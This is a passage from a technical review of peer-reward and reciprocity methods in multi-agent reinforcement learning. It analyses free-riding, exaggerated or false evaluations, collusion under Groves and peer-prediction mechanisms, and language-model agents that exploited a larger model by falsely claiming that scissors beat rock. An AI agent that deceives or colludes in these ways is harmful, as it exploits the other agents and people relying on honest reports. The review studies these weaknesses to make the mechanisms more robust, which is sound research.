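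The last two deviators learn from the same formula, so the requests must have helped. Phan and colleagues attribute this to "niceness", meaning that an agent opens an exchange with a reward. The DRIVE example suggests that requests may also help by compensating the other agents for tolerating a free-rider, which is less reassuring.

In Harvest, none of the deviations had a noticeable effect on total reward, equality or the other group measures. One reason may be that agents in Harvest exchange tokens only with neighbours they can see, while a deviator in Coin communicates with every other agent.

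These results show how a group copes with one deviator, but not whether the deviator benefits, because Phan and colleagues don't report its own reward. The equality measure for Harvest is only weak evidence of this. If eleven agents received the same reward and the deviator received twice as much, equality would fall from 1 to about 0.93, which would be easy to miss among 20 noisy runs.

A smaller token might offer some protection. With MATE's original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and a token between ⅓ and 1, defecting is still the better reply to a defector, but mutual defection is then also stable.

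### Lost messages

Phan and colleagues also made messages fail at random. Each agent failed to send a message with probability δ and failed to receive one with the same probability. A request therefore reached a given neighbour with probability (1 − δ)², and the request and its answer both arrived with probability (1 − δ)⁴.

| Failure rate δ | Request arrives | Answer also arrives |
|---|---|---|
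| 0.1 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.2% |

In four-player Coin, cooperation had already declined at a failure rate of 0.1. But even at 0.8, at least half the coins that agents took were their own colour, compared with a quarter for agents that ignore colour. This is surprisingly good, given how few exchanges were completed. For LIO agents, whose incentives could also fail, only 30–40% of the coins they took were their own colour, and at 0.8 their total reward fell below that of agents moving at random.

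In twelve-player Harvest, rates up to 0.4 had little effect on MATE. At 0.8, its results dropped sharply and its agents shared the reward less equally than agents that moved at random, though MATE still led on the other measures.

Random failures are easier to cope with than an agent that deliberately never answers, which removes the penalties for defection entirely. When a victim's answer is lost at random, a later one may still arrive, so the defector still receives some penalties.

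### Gifting and LIO

Neither gifting nor LIO seems to have been tested with recipients that ignore rewards. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that gave no incentives but still learned from those it received. The lost messages described above come closest to such a test, although those recipients responded whenever an incentive arrived.

An LIO agent calculates the effect of its incentives by assuming that the recipient learns from them. If the recipient ignored them, the agent would still calculate an effect, so it might keep giving incentives that do nothing. The loss would be small in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty for giving incentives was close to zero.

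LIO agents are also less vulnerable to the free-rider described above, because an agent that receives nothing for cooperating with a defector learns to defect.

### Cooperating only with cooperators

A free-rider that ignores its peers' evaluations still loses base reward when its partner stops cooperating. Tit-for-tat uses this loss as a deterrent by copying the partner's last move, so a permanent defector gains 4 only once. The strategy needs some adaptation for games like Coin, where no single action counts as defecting.

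Lerer and Peysakhovich built such a version for two players, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The agent first plays against itself to learn two policies, a cooperative one trained on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish one trained only on its own. During a game, it follows the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much its partner gains by departing from that policy. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more during the punishment than it gained by departing.

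In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, but gets 2 less from each round of mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. Punishing each defection for one round is therefore enough to make defecting worse than cooperating. A permanent defector then alternates between 4 and 1 and averages 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. The punishing agent averages 0.5, which is better than PED-DQN's 0 but less than the 1 from always defecting. With three rounds of punishment, the punishing agent averages 0.75 and the defector 1.75.

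The agent measures gains in expected reward instead of comparing actions, so it doesn't punish a partner for taking a different but equally good route. However, it must know its partner's rewards during training to learn the cooperative policy and calculate the gains, whereas PED-DQN agents never see one another's rewards.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) includes experiments with selfish "innovators" and with "imitators", which try to match the innovator's level of niceness to others. An imitator trains a network to estimate how each of the innovator's actions changes the imitator's own expected future reward. The discounted sum of these estimates is the innovator's niceness score. The imitator scores its own actions with the same network and, in addition to its ordinary reward, receives a penalty equal to the squared difference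 between the two scores.

Suppose an innovator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time. Cooperating gives its partner 3 more than defecting, so the niceness of a single step is +1.5 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. If an imitator cooperates with a defector, their niceness differs by 3, and the imitator's penalty is 9 before rescaling.

In the Coin game, an innovator and an imitator earned more in total than two selfish learners and took more coins of their own colour. They didn't reach the nearly perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Imitators also improved outcomes in five-player Harvest and Cleanup. When Eccles and colleagues continued training without imitators, the innovator went back to free-riding.

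An innovator receives no evaluations that it could ignore, but imitators must see its observations and actions, which PED-DQN doesn't require. The game must also be symmetric, because an imitator uses its own losses to judge how its actions affect others. In Coin, the researchers had to swap the colours in one player's view to make the game symmetric. In a group, retaliation also spreads, because every imitator that copies a free-rider harms the other imitators.

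### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues designed RQA to induce cooperation in a selfish partner without seeing its rewards or sending it any signals (*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, 2026).

An RQA agent first learns to predict its partner's actions. A neural network condenses the recent history of both players' actions into a summary of the partner's current behavior. A second network takes this summary, the current state and an action the agent is considering, and outputs the probability of each action the partner might take in response. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes abrupt changes in the summary.

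The agent then estimates how its partner would fare by swapping roles. It has a Q-function for its own rewards, Q(s, own action, partner's action). To value an outcome for the partner, it puts the partner's predicted action in the first place and its own action in the second. The cooperative policy maximises

Q(s, own, partner's) + α · Q(s, partner's predicted, own)

The defecting policy maximises the same expression with a minus sign, so it tries to do well and to hurt the partner. Morri and colleagues use the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 in their Prisoner's Dilemma. With α = 1, accurate predictions and no future rewards, the values are:

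| Agent 1, agent 2 | Own value | Value with roles swapped | Cooperative total | Defecting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D, C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative total is social welfare, and α has the same threshold of ⅓ as β in PED-DQN. The cooperative policy should therefore be just as easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues confirmed this by pairing the policy with an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to maximise only its own reward. Over ten runs, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 per round and the PPO agent 3.7, close to the 0 and 4 calculated above for PED-DQN.

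The agent avoids this by switching policies. At each step, it calculates how much less value it received than it would expect from a cooperative partner:

δ = expected value if the partner followed the cooperative policy − value given the partner's actual action

The agent adds δ to a running total G, which can't fall below zero. When G passes a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for K steps, then resets G to zero and cooperates again.

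Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time. A cooperating agent then expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. A defection adds 2.85 to G, and each cooperative move subtracts 0.15. With a threshold of 5, the agent tolerates one accidental defection, which 19 cooperative moves cancel out, but punishes two in a row. If K is 10, a permanent defector gets 4 twice and then 1 ten times, an average of 1.5. The RQA agent averages 0.83. (The threshold and K are invented for this example.)

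Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against PPO in three repeated games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, plus a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and minus a penalty of 2 for the other. The pair earns the most when both name 10, but each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The RQA agent used policies it had learned beforehand and no longer updated in one set of runs, and learned its policies while playing PPO in the other. The table shows the two players' total reward per round.

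| Game | Best possible | PPO with PPO | PPO with pre-trained RQA | PPO with learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a total this close to 6 is possible only if both players nearly always cooperate. The PPO agent learned from its base reward alone, like the free-rider, and cooperating was its best choice against the switching agent. This is good evidence that a learning free-rider will change its behaviour if exploitation no longer increases its reward.

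Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game in which agents can also freeze each other. Two PPO agents reached a total reward of 14 ± 5, compared with 18 ± 5 for a PPO agent paired with the purely cooperative RQA agent and 16 ± 2 for one paired with the switching agent. These ranges overlap and come from only five runs, so the order is uncertain. Punishment might do harm here because the switching agent attempted about twice as many freezes as the cooperative agent, and a frozen partner can't clean the river.

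RQA replaces the partner's own report of how an event affected it with a guess. Morri and colleagues say that the two players need the same available actions and the same kind of game, though not equal payoffs. RQA worked when they changed one player's payoffs without changing their order. A drone that values speed would learn little about a drone that values battery life by swapping roles. The agents also saw the full state of the game and each other's actions. The published formula for training the policy uses the partner's actual action probabilities, which seems to contradict the claim that the method doesn't need access to them. The agent could presumably use its own predictions instead.

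The method handles only two players, so the agent always knows whom to punish. In the eight-player public goods game, a player that withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider lowers the reward of each of the other seven players by 0.25, and six of them may have done nothing wrong. A peer's evaluation, by contrast, can lower one agent's reshaped reward without affecting anyone else, provided that agent learns from it.

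### Language models that resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues applied conditional cooperation to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). They first trained several open models on their own rewards in three two-player games, and all the models became greedy. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a training method that makes an agent's concern for its partner depend on how well the agent itself has done.

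An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average result in that situation, much like a PED-DQN signal. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, agent 1 learns from

A₁(t) + w · A₂(t) · γ · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

PED-DQN gives the partner's evaluation a fixed positive weight. The method described here instead uses a weight that depends on agent 1's recent advantages and can become negative. Suppose agent 1's only earlier advantage is −3, because its partner has just defected. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × (−3) = −2.43, so the method reinforces actions that hurt the partner. If the earlier advantage were positive, the method would reinforce actions that help the partner.

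In two of the games, players divide items that are worth 1 or 10 to each of them, so the pair does best when each item goes to the player who values it more. If the players together ask for more than there is, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. The values are public in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, they depend on privately drawn hands of rock, paper or scissors, and the players exchange messages before making their requests. Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight random seeds. The table shows average rewards per round, with the first player's reward first.

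| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Always cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, always cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The trained agents lost almost nothing to greedy partners and did much better than greedy agents when they played each other. They also took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, so they would probably exploit a compliant PED-DQN agent to some extent.

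Piche and colleagues then stopped training these agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers instead trained new agents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, the new agents learned to exploit it. Some did so by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

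Advantage Alignment was less reliable than these averages suggest. Two of the eight seeds ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts to train a model from another family, Olmo 3, failed. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which are easy to obtain when an agent trains against copies of itself. If the other agent had a different owner, that owner would have to supply them honestly. After training, an agent needs only its own observations, so it can retaliate against a partner that sends no signals, which a trained PED-DQN agent cannot do.

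## What happens when an agent sends false evaluations?

A PED-DQN agent computes its evaluations with a fixed formula, so it can't learn to send false ones on its own. But its owner could change the code, or an attacker could take control of the agent. False evaluations benefit the sender if other agents respond to them with behaviour that raises the sender's base reward.

### How exaggeration pays

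Suppose agent 1 can do a favour that lowers its own reward by 5 and raises agent 2's by 1. With β = 1 and honest signals, agent 1 refuses, because the favour changes its reshaped reward by −5 + 1 = −4. If agent 2 multiplies all its signals by six, the change becomes −5 + 6 = 1, so agent 1 learns to do the favour. Agent 2 gains 1, but social welfare falls by 4.

Lowering β weakens honest evaluations without limiting false ones, because agent 2 can compensate by exaggerating its signals more. With β = 0.1, it has to multiply them by slightly more than 50.

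Once agent 1 reliably does the favour, agent 2's exaggeration rarely changes the signal it sends. Agent 2 has come to expect the favour, so its honest signal would be 0, and six times 0 is still 0. On the rare occasions when agent 1 refuses, agent 2 sends −6 instead of −1.

Now suppose each agent can do the other such a favour, and each owner decides whether its agent exaggerates. The table shows base rewards, with agent 1's first.

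| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is honest** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **Agent 1 exaggerates** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

An owner gains 1 by exaggerating, whatever the other owner does, but both owners lose 4 if both exaggerate. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, like the owners' choice of whether to comply with the signals they receive.

### Why recipients can't check a signal

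Sending a false signal doesn't reduce the sender's reward, and the recipient can't tell what the honest signal would be because it can't see the sender's base reward or expectations. The recipient could check whether a sender's signals average about zero, as honest signals should once the sender's expectations are accurate. But this test mostly catches harmless lies. If a permanent peer adds −1 to every signal, all the recipient's actions look worse by the same amount, so its preferences stay the same. Harmful lies depend on what the recipient did, and a sender can make them average about zero, for example by sending −5 whenever a neighbour picks an apple and small positive signals the rest of the time.

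Constant negative evaluations can affect behaviour when agents count as peers only while they are in view. In Harvest, an agent that always sent −1 would make every step near it less rewarding, which might drive its neighbours away.

### One liar among four peers

With several peers, the effect of a lie depends on how the recipient combines the signals. Suppose agent 1 has four peers, β is 1, and agent 1 gets a reshaped reward of 0 for doing nothing. It can also take an action that earns it 1. In the first column, the action harms nobody and every peer is honest. In the second, the action still harms nobody, but the peer that should have sent 2 sends −20. In the third, every peer is honest, but the action lowers one peer's reward by 8.

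| Way of combining the signals | Harmless action: 0, 1, 1, 2 | Harmless action with one lie: 0, 1, 1, −20 | Harmful action: 0, 0, 0, −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Minimum | 0 | −20 | −8 |
| Average after clipping to ±2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Agent 1 adds the combined signal to its own gain of 1. With the average or the minimum, it avoids the harmful action, but the lie makes it avoid the harmless one too. With the other three rules, it takes the harmless action despite the lie, but it also takes the harmful one, which lowers welfare by 7.

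PED-DQN averages the peers' signals. Lowering a false signal by 4 lowers the average by 1, so a liar can move the average to any value. If PED-DQN used the minimum instead, the liar wouldn't even need to offset the other peers' signals.

Clipping replaces any signal beyond a limit with the limit. With a limit of 2, a liar among four peers can move the average by at most 1. In the two-player example, the liar can send at most 2 for the favour and −2 for a refusal. The difference of 4 is less than the 5 the other player loses by doing the favour. However, clipping also hides the size of large losses, so a loss of 8 counts as 2. A limit high enough to leave every honest signal unchanged offers little protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, honest signals can range from −10 to 10.

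The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest signals and averages the rest. With four peers, this is the same as the median, but in larger groups the two can differ. If three of eleven peers each lose 8 from an action and the others are unaffected, the trimmed mean is about −1.8 and the median is 0. The median discards any loss that affects fewer than half the peers. It also fails when half the peers lie. If two of four peers falsely report −20 and the others report 0 and 1, the median is −10.

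A rule that uses only the four numbers cannot distinguish a false −8 from a true one. In peer evaluations, an isolated extreme value may be the only evidence that an action seriously harmed one agent, but robust statistical methods usually treat such values as errors.

### False messages in DRIVE

DRIVE's penalty comes from the neighbour with the lowest response. Suppose a cooperating agent receives a reward of 1, and its four neighbours have also averaged 1. If all four respond honestly, every response is 0 and the agent learns from a reward of 1. If one falsely responds with −20, the agent learns from −19. Adding honest neighbours doesn't reduce this penalty. If the penalty were instead an average over forty neighbours, the same lie would lower the reward by only 0.5.

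Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false response could impose an unjustified penalty and undermine cooperation, and call this "a fragility and limitation of DRIVE". They add in their appendix that misreporting doesn't fundamentally break the mechanism as long as most responses are truthful. But a truthful majority can't outweigh a single false response that is lower. Their formula for groups with adversarial agents takes the minimum over compliant neighbours only, and an agent can't tell which neighbours are compliant.

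Under DRIVE's formula, a false response can't cancel a lower true one, so DRIVE still penalises a defector that follows the protocol if a victim answers honestly. But a liar can penalise cooperators just as heavily, and then they have no reason to prefer cooperating.

Altmann and colleagues also consider agents that send a request after doing worse than expected, and predict that this would have little effect. They don't discuss an agent that overstates its reward in a request, which could do more damage. In the favour example, suppose agent 2 claims a reward of 10 whenever agent 1 does the favour and otherwise sends nothing. If agent 1's average reward is 0, it answers 0 − 10 = −10. It subtracts this answer from its own reward of −5, which gives −5 + 10 = 5, so it learns to do the favour. Agent 2 can ignore the −10 it receives and learn from its base reward. With several neighbours, the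 highest claim sets the bonus.

MATE limits the damage because its tokens have a fixed size. With a token of 1, a false rejection can lower the requester's reward by at most 1.

For future versions of DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues suggest more redundant ways of combining responses, random audits, consensus, and identifying individual agents so that others can respond to them separately. An audit could work if the auditor could see the sender's rewards and value estimates, though agents with different owners might refuse to share them. They cite MEDIATE as an example of consensus, but agents can agree on a token even when one of them has entered a false value. In the earlier example, tokens of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 gave an agreed value of 1.1. If the third agent entered 10 instead, the agreed value would be about 3.9, and the secret sharing in Altmann and colleagues' protocol would help to hide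 who had raised it.

### A review of deception

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviewed these risks soon after LIO and gifting appeared. Chelărescu counts any method that lets agents change one another's rewards as "social learning". Most studies of these methods use groups of identical or very similar agents. Chelărescu asks what would happen if one agent competed with the rest and could still influence their rewards.

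The review quotes Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Agent 2's exaggerated signals fit this definition. The review's own use of the term covers both hiding one's true intentions and deliberately convincing others that a suboptimal strategy is in their best interest.

The second kind is hard to distinguish from the normal effects of peer incentives, because even honest PED-DQN signals can lead an agent to accept less base reward, for example by cooperating with a defector. A PED-DQN signal is false if it differs from the value the formula gives for the sender's actual experience. A LIO incentive doesn't describe how an event affected its sender, so it can't be false in this sense, even if it leads the recipient into a loss.

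One question Chelărescu leaves open is how these methods make deception possible. For example, in Harvest, an agent that can give unlimited gifts could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself.

To detect deception, an agent could repeatedly test how another behaves when given a chance to cheat. This assumes that an agent that cheats once will always cheat, which is doubtful for agents that keep learning. Chelărescu considers such tests highly unethical because they deliberately tempt agents to misbehave. The review also mentions judging an agent from its messages on a communication channel that takes little effort to use, which would be less intrusive.

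Protecting agents from false evaluations is also difficult. Agents could penalise anyone who gains an unfair advantage, but they would have to know whether that agent succeeded through deception or skill. Chelărescu also suggests letting agents reject incentives from givers with a bad reputation. It remains unclear why such methods are desirable at all, and how much risk they would create in critical infrastructure such as fleets of self-driving cars.

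The review then considers how nine assumptions would change the problem, such as that agents can choose their partners, form teams, or rely on a central coordinator. A coordinator that distributes rewards and isn't benevolent could manipulate every agent, and Chelărescu argues that agents should be able to refuse its rewards and penalties. In discussing centralised training, Chelărescu cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2020) in which attackers manipulated what one agent on a StarCraft II team observed. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The experiment shows how much damage one compromised agent can do, but it didn't involve false evaluations.

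The review discusses PED-DQN under the assumption that cooperating agents have different goals, and suggests testing whether it makes deception less effective. The favour example gives little reason to expect that it would, because the deceiver uses PED-DQN's own signals to deceive.

### Experiments with liars

The review contains no experiments, and no one seems to have since published an experiment in which evaluators in a peer-reward scheme lie, collude or are controlled by an attacker. Raissouni and colleagues tested reputation filtering, and the MATE experiments included deviating agents, but neither set of tests included false messages.

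Researchers on peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers provide services directly to one another, have more practical experience with false reports. Some users take without giving. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse, 2023) presents a protocol that combines local evaluations of how cooperative each peer has been. It must withstand misreporting and Sybil attacks, in which one participant creates many fake identities. The protocol limits what a selfish peer can gain without giving something up. Nasrulin and colleagues deployed it to 27,259 internet users and simulated it on a blockchain network, and they report that cooperation persisted even when most peers were selfish.

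A Sybil attack would also defeat a median of peer evaluations, since five fake peers can outvote four honest ones. Robots that evaluate only neighbours they can see are harder to fake than software agents that need only an account. But Nasrulin and colleagues studied network protocols, and their results don't show how agents would learn from rewards distorted by false evaluations.

### Groves payments

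Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as reward design from the opposite perspective. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honest reporting is best for every participant, whatever the others report.

The mechanisms named after the economist Theodore Groves have this property. They work in three steps:

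1. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome.
2. A planner chooses the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each agent receives the total that the *others* reported for this outcome, minus an amount that its own report can't affect.

An agent therefore ends up with its own true value plus the others' reported values, minus a term it can't change. If it reports honestly, the planner maximises this sum. At β = 1, the reshaped reward in two-player PED-DQN has the same form. It is the agent's own reward plus its peer's, minus an expectation that the agent's current action can't affect.

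In the most common version, the subtracted amount is the highest total the others could have had without the agent. The net deduction from each agent's reward then equals the loss that its report causes the others. If agent 2 values the favour at 1 but reports 6, the reported total is 6 − 5 = 1, and the planner orders the favour. The other agent's loss of 5 is deducted from agent 2's reward, which leaves agent 2 with 1 − 5 = −4. With an honest report it would have had 0. If the favour were really worth 8 to agent 2, it would get the favour by reporting honestly and gain 8 − 5 = 3.

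PED-DQN lacks the conditions that make Groves payments work. It has no planner that compares reported values before anyone acts. Its reshaped rewards are also used only in training, while a Groves payment must matter to whoever decides what to report. An owner who cares only about base reward loses nothing when their agent's reshaped reward falls.

An agent could learn to exaggerate even if it chose its signals to maximise its own reshaped reward, because its peers' signals can leave out the losses its lies cause them. PED-DQN subtracts the learned value of the action taken when it computes each signal. The favour lowers agent 1's reward by 5, but once agent 1's Mission DQN has learned to expect this loss, its signal to agent 2 is −5 − (−5) = 0.

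Under Groves payments, honesty is best for each agent acting alone, but colluding agents can gain by sending false reports. Suppose a favour would leave agent 1 worse off by 5, and agents 2 and 3 each value it at 1 but report 6. The reported total is 12 − 5 = 7, so the planner orders the favour. Without agent 2's report, the total for the others would be 6 − 5 = 1, and the planner would still order the favour, so agent 2 pays nothing. The same is true of agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 each gain 1, while agent 1 loses 5.

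Honest agents may also prefer not to take part. In the original two-player case, agent 1's honest report prevents a favour worth 1 to agent 2, so agent 1 must pay 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* defines a mechanism as individually rational if honest participation is at least as good as abstaining. This mechanism would not be individually rational if agent 1 could refuse the favour by abstaining.

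Researchers have combined these payments with reinforcement learning, but the planner does the learning. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), agents report their rewards to an algorithm that learns which policy to follow. The mechanism is asymptotically truthful, meaning that any advantage from lying disappears in the long run. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) does something similar with previously recorded data and analyses truthfulness when other agents may be lying. (VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.)

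### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the truth. As *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains, the basic version uses an agent's report to predict what another agent will report. Suppose two agents watch the same event, and when one sees harm, there is an 80% chance that the other does too. Reporting harm then counts as predicting an 80% chance that the other agent reports harm, and the reward depends on how accurate this prediction is. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always reporting harm.

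A later version, the correlated agreement mechanism, removes the reward for such empty agreement. An agent gains 1 if its report matches its partner's report on the same event, and loses 1 if it matches the partner's report on the previous event. Suppose the partner reports honestly, and both agents see harm in 40% of events, neither does in another 40%, and only one does in the remaining 20%.

| Agent's reports | Match on the same event | Match with the previous event | Average payment |
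|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always the opposite | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Always "harm" | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If both agents always report the opposite, they match as often as honest agents and also earn 0.3. The payments therefore can't distinguish complete honesty from consistent reversal. An outside fact, such as harm being rarer than its absence, could help tell them apart.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two agents that learn how to report. They first proved that the agents may not learn to report truthfully even if they have no regret, meaning that in the long run neither could have earned noticeably more on average with one fixed way of reporting. Under any mechanism that bases rewards on a fixed number of recent reports, two such agents can collude by agreeing on a sequence of reports in advance and ignoring what they see.

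The positive result covers agents that choose among reporting strategies according to how much each strategy would have earned so far. With the correlated agreement mechanism, two such agents end up either both reporting honestly or both reporting the reverse. Once honest reporting would have earned the most for both agents, they choose it more often, which increases its advantage. Uninformative strategies can't build up an advantage because their accumulated payments always stay between −1 and 1.

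The proof covers only reports with two possible values. A later revision of the paper adds the condition that the chance of choosing any other strategy must fall fast enough as the leading strategy's lead grows. Feng and colleagues also note that their simulations don't verify the theorem. The code generated observations without the required correlation, and the researchers counted pairs as having converged even if they had settled on uninformative reports.

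Peer prediction's correlation requirement is a serious obstacle for PED-DQN. Peer prediction assumes that both agents observe related evidence about the same thing, but PED-DQN agents report their own gains and losses. When two agents race for an apple, one gets more reward than it expected and the other gets less, so their honest reports disagree. If an event harms only one of five agents, that agent's honest negative report disagrees with the other four. Peer prediction would then penalise the honest reports that peer evaluation needs.

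Peer prediction is better suited to language models, because several models can answer the same question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train them. The classical guarantee requires all participants to start with the same beliefs about how likely different observations are, which the paper calls unrealistic. Its new theorem drops this requirement if the pool of participants is large and diverse, but a PED-DQN agent may see only a few peers. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) scores models by a determinant calculated from how often their answers occur together, and concludes that honesty is a dominant strategy. However, swapping the labels of all answers gives the same score. If the other models always give the same answer, the determinant is zero whatever a model reports, so honesty doesn't improve its score.

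*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) is the closest work that combines peer prediction with multi-agent reinforcement learning. It adds "imaginary rewards", based on peer prediction, to encourage agents to share truthful information about an environment that each sees only in part. Ohsawa reports state-of-the-art performance in predator-prey, traffic junction and StarCraft tasks. But these rewards depend on whether the shared information is valid, and no one seems to have used peer prediction to score evaluations that change other agents' rewards.
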